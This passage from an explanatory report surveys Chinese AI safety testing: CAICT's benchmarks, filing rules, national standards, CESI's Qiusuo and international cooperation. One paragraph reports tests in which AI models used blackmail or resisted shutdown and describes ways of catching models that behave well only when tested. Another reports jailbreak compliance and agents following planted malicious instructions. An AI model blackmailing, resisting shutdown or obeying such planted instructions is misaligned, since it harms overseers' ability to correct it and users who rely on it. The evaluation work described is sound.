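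Ding compared three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025 and called CAICT's "the clear standout in terms of regular updates", with new results every quarter. SuperCLUE-Safety, from the group behind the SuperCLUE leaderboard, came out in September 2023, and its GitHub page had not changed since January 2024. In the meantime, the group had updated its other benchmarks about once a week. Flames, a test of models' values by Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, had last changed in December 2023.

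The comparison is slightly unfair to SuperCLUE, which published a separate security benchmark with a police research institute in December 2024. Developers can also run some public benchmarks themselves, without waiting for the organisers to hold a new round. Still, a test soon becomes useless if nobody applies it to new models, and CAICT can draw on its alliance for new models to test.

The 2026 assessments are broader and look more like certification. Companies register, CAICT tests their products in June and July, and it then issues certificates and publicises the results. Ding lists five categories and picks out an example from each:

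| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Safety of the AI itself | Safety and security of coding models |
| AI platforms | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing large models |
| AI applications | Safety and security of AI smartphones |
| AI used for security | Agents that automate security work |
| AI infrastructure | How autonomously AI writes code |

Only some of these examples concern the dangers of a model. The test of security agents, for instance, measures how well AI can help defenders. The registration system also affects who gets tested. CAICT could download the open-source coding models that it tested in 2025, but a company that expects to fail a voluntary assessment can choose not to take part. Customers can therefore infer almost nothing about a product from its lack of a certificate.

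### How far the tests reach severe risks

Cybersecurity is the area where CAICT has come closest to testing a severe risk. In the November report, it warns that coding models could make autonomous, large-scale cyberattacks possible. Its coding test measures whether a model will write harmful code on request, but a real attack also requires finding a way into a network, moving between machines and avoiding defences. PACEbench, which Shanghai AI Lab developed with Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, tests more of that process. According to AI Safety in China, seven leading models managed some simple tasks in 2025, but none got past real defences. Models have become much more capable since then, so both the PACEbench result and CAICT's ratings need updating.

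The tests provide much less information about biological weapons. The first round included questions on dangerous chemicals, but according to the published definitions, CAICT scored whether a model answered appropriately or refused. This tests the model's safeguards, but doesn't show how much the model could help someone who got past them. Measuring that would require testing what the model knows and whether its advice works. Concordia AI found no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the November report and called this surprising, because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had earlier stressed their importance. In its January 2026 governance report, CAICT mentions biological and chemical weapons only briefly, for example as a danger whose probability is hard to calculate.

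CAICT follows research on deception. In the governance report, it cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84% of cases to avoid being shut down, and one in which OpenAI's o3 resisted shutdown in seven of 100 trials. It also describes ways to catch a model that behaves well only during tests. Testers can mislead the model about whether it is in a test, hide a test inside a routine task, or monitor the model's reasoning along with its answers. But CAICT credits these methods to foreign groups such as Anthropic and Apollo Research and gives no results from using them on Chinese models.

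The November report explains part of this gap. CAICT ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rates loss of control a "medium-low priority" because it considers it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term. It ranks data leaks from chatbots higher because they already happen.

This method is a sensible way to allocate a regulator's time but a worse way to decide what to test. Likelihood and maturity overlap, because immature technology is unlikely to do much damage, so the method lowers the priority of future risks twice. A regulator would also find out through testing that a risk has become more likely. CAICT partly accepts this, since it calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. That would mean regularly running a few tests for loss of control, even if today's models pass them all.

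Shanghai AI Lab's SALAD-Bench includes tests of whether a model will help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) assesses severe risks by looking at where a model is deployed, who might cause harm and which abilities would make the harm possible. CAICT and the Lab already have a joint research centre for large models, though IAPS says the centre has little particular focus on safety. It would be an obvious place to combine CAICT's regular testing rounds and industry contacts with the Lab's larger set of tests for severe risks.

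## How the results are used in regulation, standards and international work

A Fangsheng score has no legal force of its own. Chinese law requires some companies to test their models before offering them to the public, and a national standard describes how to measure what models can do. Fangsheng is separate from both, although one company may well deal with all three.

| | Status | Who tests | Result |
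|---|---|---|---|
| Filing of public AI services | Legal duty | The provider or a firm it hires, with checks by the regulator | Permission to offer the service |
| GB/T 45288.2-2025 | Recommended national standard | Anyone who adopts it | Scores for separate abilities |
| Fangsheng | Voluntary assessment | CAICT | Rankings |

### Filing a public AI service

Since August 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to file them with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. They apply through the CAC's office in their province and submit a safety report on the service. An app that only calls a model another company has already filed can use a simpler procedure called registration.

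TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote the instructions for the report. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) covers 31 risks, from incitement to subvert the state to breach of copyright. These are its main numerical tests:

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
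| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions about the 31 risks | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

Unlike CAICT's Safety Score, the last two tests, taken together, fail a model that refuses every question. The questions a model should answer include some on China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company also can't pass by blocking every sensitive subject.

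The provider may hire another organisation to run the assessment or do it itself, in which case it can write the questions, put them to its own model and mark the answers. The provider's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legal matters must sign the report, so someone is at least answerable for it. CAC officials also question models directly.

Because the refusal test uses small samples, a model that falls below the required refusal rate can pass by chance. A model that refuses 93% of forbidden questions has roughly a one in ten chance of reaching the required 95% on a sample of 300, and TC260 sets no limit on repeat attempts.

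No published rule is known to require a Fangsheng score for filing, or to allow one in place of the assessment report. TC260's document doesn't name any benchmark. A company could hire CAICT as its outside assessor or attach CAICT's results as supporting evidence. But the report must also cover matters that a benchmark can't measure, such as where the training data came from, whether people consented to the use of their personal information, and how users can complain.

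More than 30 organisations are listed as drafters of the 2024 requirements, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Zhipu, but CAICT is not among them. One of the individual drafters listed has the same name as CAICT's head of AI safety work, Shi Lin. The list doesn't give employers, so they may be different people.

TC260 told providers to watch for long-term risks, including AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make biological weapons, but specified no test for them. It has since turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the first draft of that standard omitted the long-term risks.

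Some local governments pay for help with filing. In late 2025, Shanghai's Xuhui district offered up to 1.25 million yuan for a contractor to train local model companies, guide them through filing and regularly test the safety of their algorithms. The tender's summary of the work doesn't specify a benchmark.

### The national standard for testing large models

The Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分*, or GB/T 45288.2-2025, took effect on 28 February 2025. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies must follow only if a law or contract requires it.

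The standard covers 46 tasks, from classifying text to generating video with sound. Testers give a text model 12 basic tasks and, if it passes, five harder ones covering mathematics, long texts, code and structured data. The standard doesn't define a pass. Testers must use at least 200 items for each ability, run the test three times and average the results. A full test of a text model therefore requires at least 17 × 200 × 3 = 10,200 answers.

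Repeating the test evens out random variation in a model's answers but doesn't make up for a small number of questions. At a score of 80%, a 200-item test has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, however often the model takes it. Fangsheng-Code2.0 has 287 cases, which would be enough for one of the standard's two coding tasks but not for both, unless some cases counted toward each.

A program can mark tasks that have clear answers. For much of the rest, people score the answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, truthfulness and harmfulness. Harmful content includes anything that conflicts with "socialist core values", so political content can affect a score even in a test of general ability. Testers may also use AI judges, but people have to check the results.

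The Standardization Administration of China doesn't supply a question set, so two laboratories could follow the standard and still rank the same models differently. CAICT could run Fangsheng according to the standard, but it is unclear whether it does.

CAICT is not among the drafters, which is odd because it had been testing large models since 2022. The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), which also answers to MIIT, heads the list. The list also includes BAAI and Tianjin University, two of CAICT's three partners in publishing Fangsheng, along with Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu. The simplest explanation for CAICT's absence is that MIIT leaves this kind of standard to CESI, but no source confirms it.

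China has issued more than 40 national AI standards since the start of 2025, according to TMTPost's *2025年至今中国已经研制发布40余项人工智能国家标准* (June 2026). One of them grades how intelligent phones and other devices are. Although this standard is only recommended, the government uses it to help carry out its industrial support policies.

### Qiusuo, the benchmark built on the standards

Qiusuo (求索, roughly "seeking") turns the national standards into working tests. Version 4.0 came out on 13 October 2026 with 16 tools for hardware, models, safety and industrial uses. CESI almost certainly runs it. Beijing News' *“求索”4.0上线！国内首个人工智能全产业链评测基准发布* (2026) doesn't name the operator, but the official who explains the system is Bao Wei of CESI, one of the main drafters of GB/T 45288.2.

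Qiusuo overlaps with nearly everything CAICT tests. Like Fangsheng, it covers language models, agents, robots and software engineering. It also has tools for AI safety and computing hardware, which CAICT covers in the AI Safety Benchmark and AISHPerf. The two systems differ in openness. Bao said CESI had published the code of lighter versions of its computing, model and agent tools so that companies could reproduce the tests. It is unclear how much of the full question bank those versions contain.

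Qiusuo also has a more official role in choosing models. In December 2025, 科技日报 reported, citing the market regulator, that results from Qiusuo-LMBench, the part that tests large models, had been used to draw up a "whitelist" of models to guide purchases by state-owned companies. The regulator also said that China's national accreditation body had recognised the testing capability behind Qiusuo-LMBench, and that the standard's tools had completed more than 1,000 evaluation tasks and called models over 950,000 times. That is about 950 calls per task, less than a tenth of what a full test of one text model needs, so most of these tasks were probably partial tests.

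Finance associations in Sichuan and Chongqing published *大语言模型金融领域应用评测指南* (2025) to help financial institutions compare and choose language models. Its only normative reference, meaning a document that users need in order to apply the guide, is GB/T 45288.2.

There is no comparable documented case of a public buyer, ministry programme or local policy requiring a Fangsheng score. Chinese tenders are scattered across many websites, so some cases may have gone unnoticed, and a high ranking can influence a buyer without being written into a contract. But on the public evidence, CESI's system has more influence on state purchasing.

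The two systems are best seen as rivals with somewhat different uses. CAICT's regular rounds show which models lead at a given time, while CESI's tests help a buyer check whether a model meets a common standard. A company can enter both. Having two institutes under one ministry test the same models could be useful to buyers, if both published enough to compare their results.

### Voluntary rules and the AIIA safety commitments

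CAICT has more influence over voluntary rules, mainly through AIIA. In 2019 the alliance drafted a pledge in which companies promised to keep AI safe and controllable and to help write standards for doing so. In 2024, CAICT and Concordia AI collected examples of good practice in managing the risks of advanced AI. Their subjects, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, include adversarial testing, protecting a model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, and "responsible extension plans", which are apparently similar to Western developers' policies requiring stronger safeguards for more dangerous abilities.

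AIIA organised its newer AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, and CAICT is involved because it leads AIIA. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, initially signed. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models for risks and be more open about their safety work. The commitments are voluntary, and a company can test its models without taking part in CAICT's rounds or publishing a score.

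In October 2023, AIIA announced a "Deep Alignment" project with CAICT to write a guide to aligning AI with human values and build tools for measuring alignment. A year later, IAPS could find no outputs from the project.

### CAICT as a counterpart to AI safety institutes

IAPS based its comparison on three activities of the British and American AI safety institutes: technical research (including evaluations), standards work and international cooperation. It credited CAICT with all three but recommended it to foreign institutes particularly for evaluations. CAICT had government backing, experience testing other organisations' models and close contact with Chinese developers. For example, a foreign institute that wanted to discuss testing models for cyberattack skills would find people at CAICT who do related work.

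CAICT had also called for such cooperation in a November 2023 paper on governing large models, which asked countries to explore testing methods together while respecting each other's "cultural diversity" and "political security". The second condition is an obstacle because CAICT's safety tests include politically sensitive content, and a foreign institute that helped improve them could end up aiding censorship. The two sides could avoid much of this problem by working only on subjects such as malware or chemical weapons, where their aims are similar.

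CAICT's commercial ties to the companies it tests are another limit. A foreign institute would also have to check who it was dealing with inside AIIA. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* notes that almost all the expert advisers to the alliance's ethics working group came from universities with especially close ties to the Chinese military.

Institutions on both the Chinese and American sides have changed since IAPS made its case in October 2024. In February 2025, at the time of the Paris AI summit, Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. CAICT is a member, along with BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and Tsinghua University. The association gives foreign governments an obvious first contact, but it is a network of existing bodies, so governments still need its members for technical work. In June 2025, the American institute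 became CAISI, with a stronger focus on national security and American competitiveness. That probably made cooperation with a Chinese ministry's think tank less likely.

### CAISI's test of DeepSeek

CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek models on 30 September 2025, about two months after CAICT rated two DeepSeek models in its coding safety test. CAISI named every model it tested, and compared R1, a newer version called R1-0528, and V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks.

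DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models complied with 8%. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. A company could use these figures to choose a model, but not CAICT's ratings, which do not name the models.

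CAISI ran DeepSeek's models on its own servers, which kept the questions from the developer. CAICT could do the same with open models.

CAISI is no more neutral about nationality than CAICT. Its parent, the US Commerce Department, promotes American AI and presented the evaluation as a warning against relying on foreign models. Three of the four American models were proprietary, which puts DeepSeek at a disadvantage because proprietary services can add safeguards that a downloadable model lacks. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American ones. CAICT asks political questions too, and might reward an answer that CAISI would penalize. But CAISI reported its jailbreaking results separately, so outsiders can still use them if they discount its political measure.

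### International work

CAICT's documented international work is mostly on standards. Its AI institute and the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, wrote a report on global AI standards (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Five CAICT staff, including Shi Lin, co-wrote the report, which also credits people from the British Standards Institution and the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

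These contacts could help CAICT compare testing methods with foreign experts, but there is no public record of CAICT running a joint test with a foreign government institute. 科技日报 reports that China has prepared English, Lao and Khmer versions of the large-model series of national standards for use in Southeast Asia. So if countries there adopt a Chinese way of testing models, it may be CESI's rather than CAICT's.
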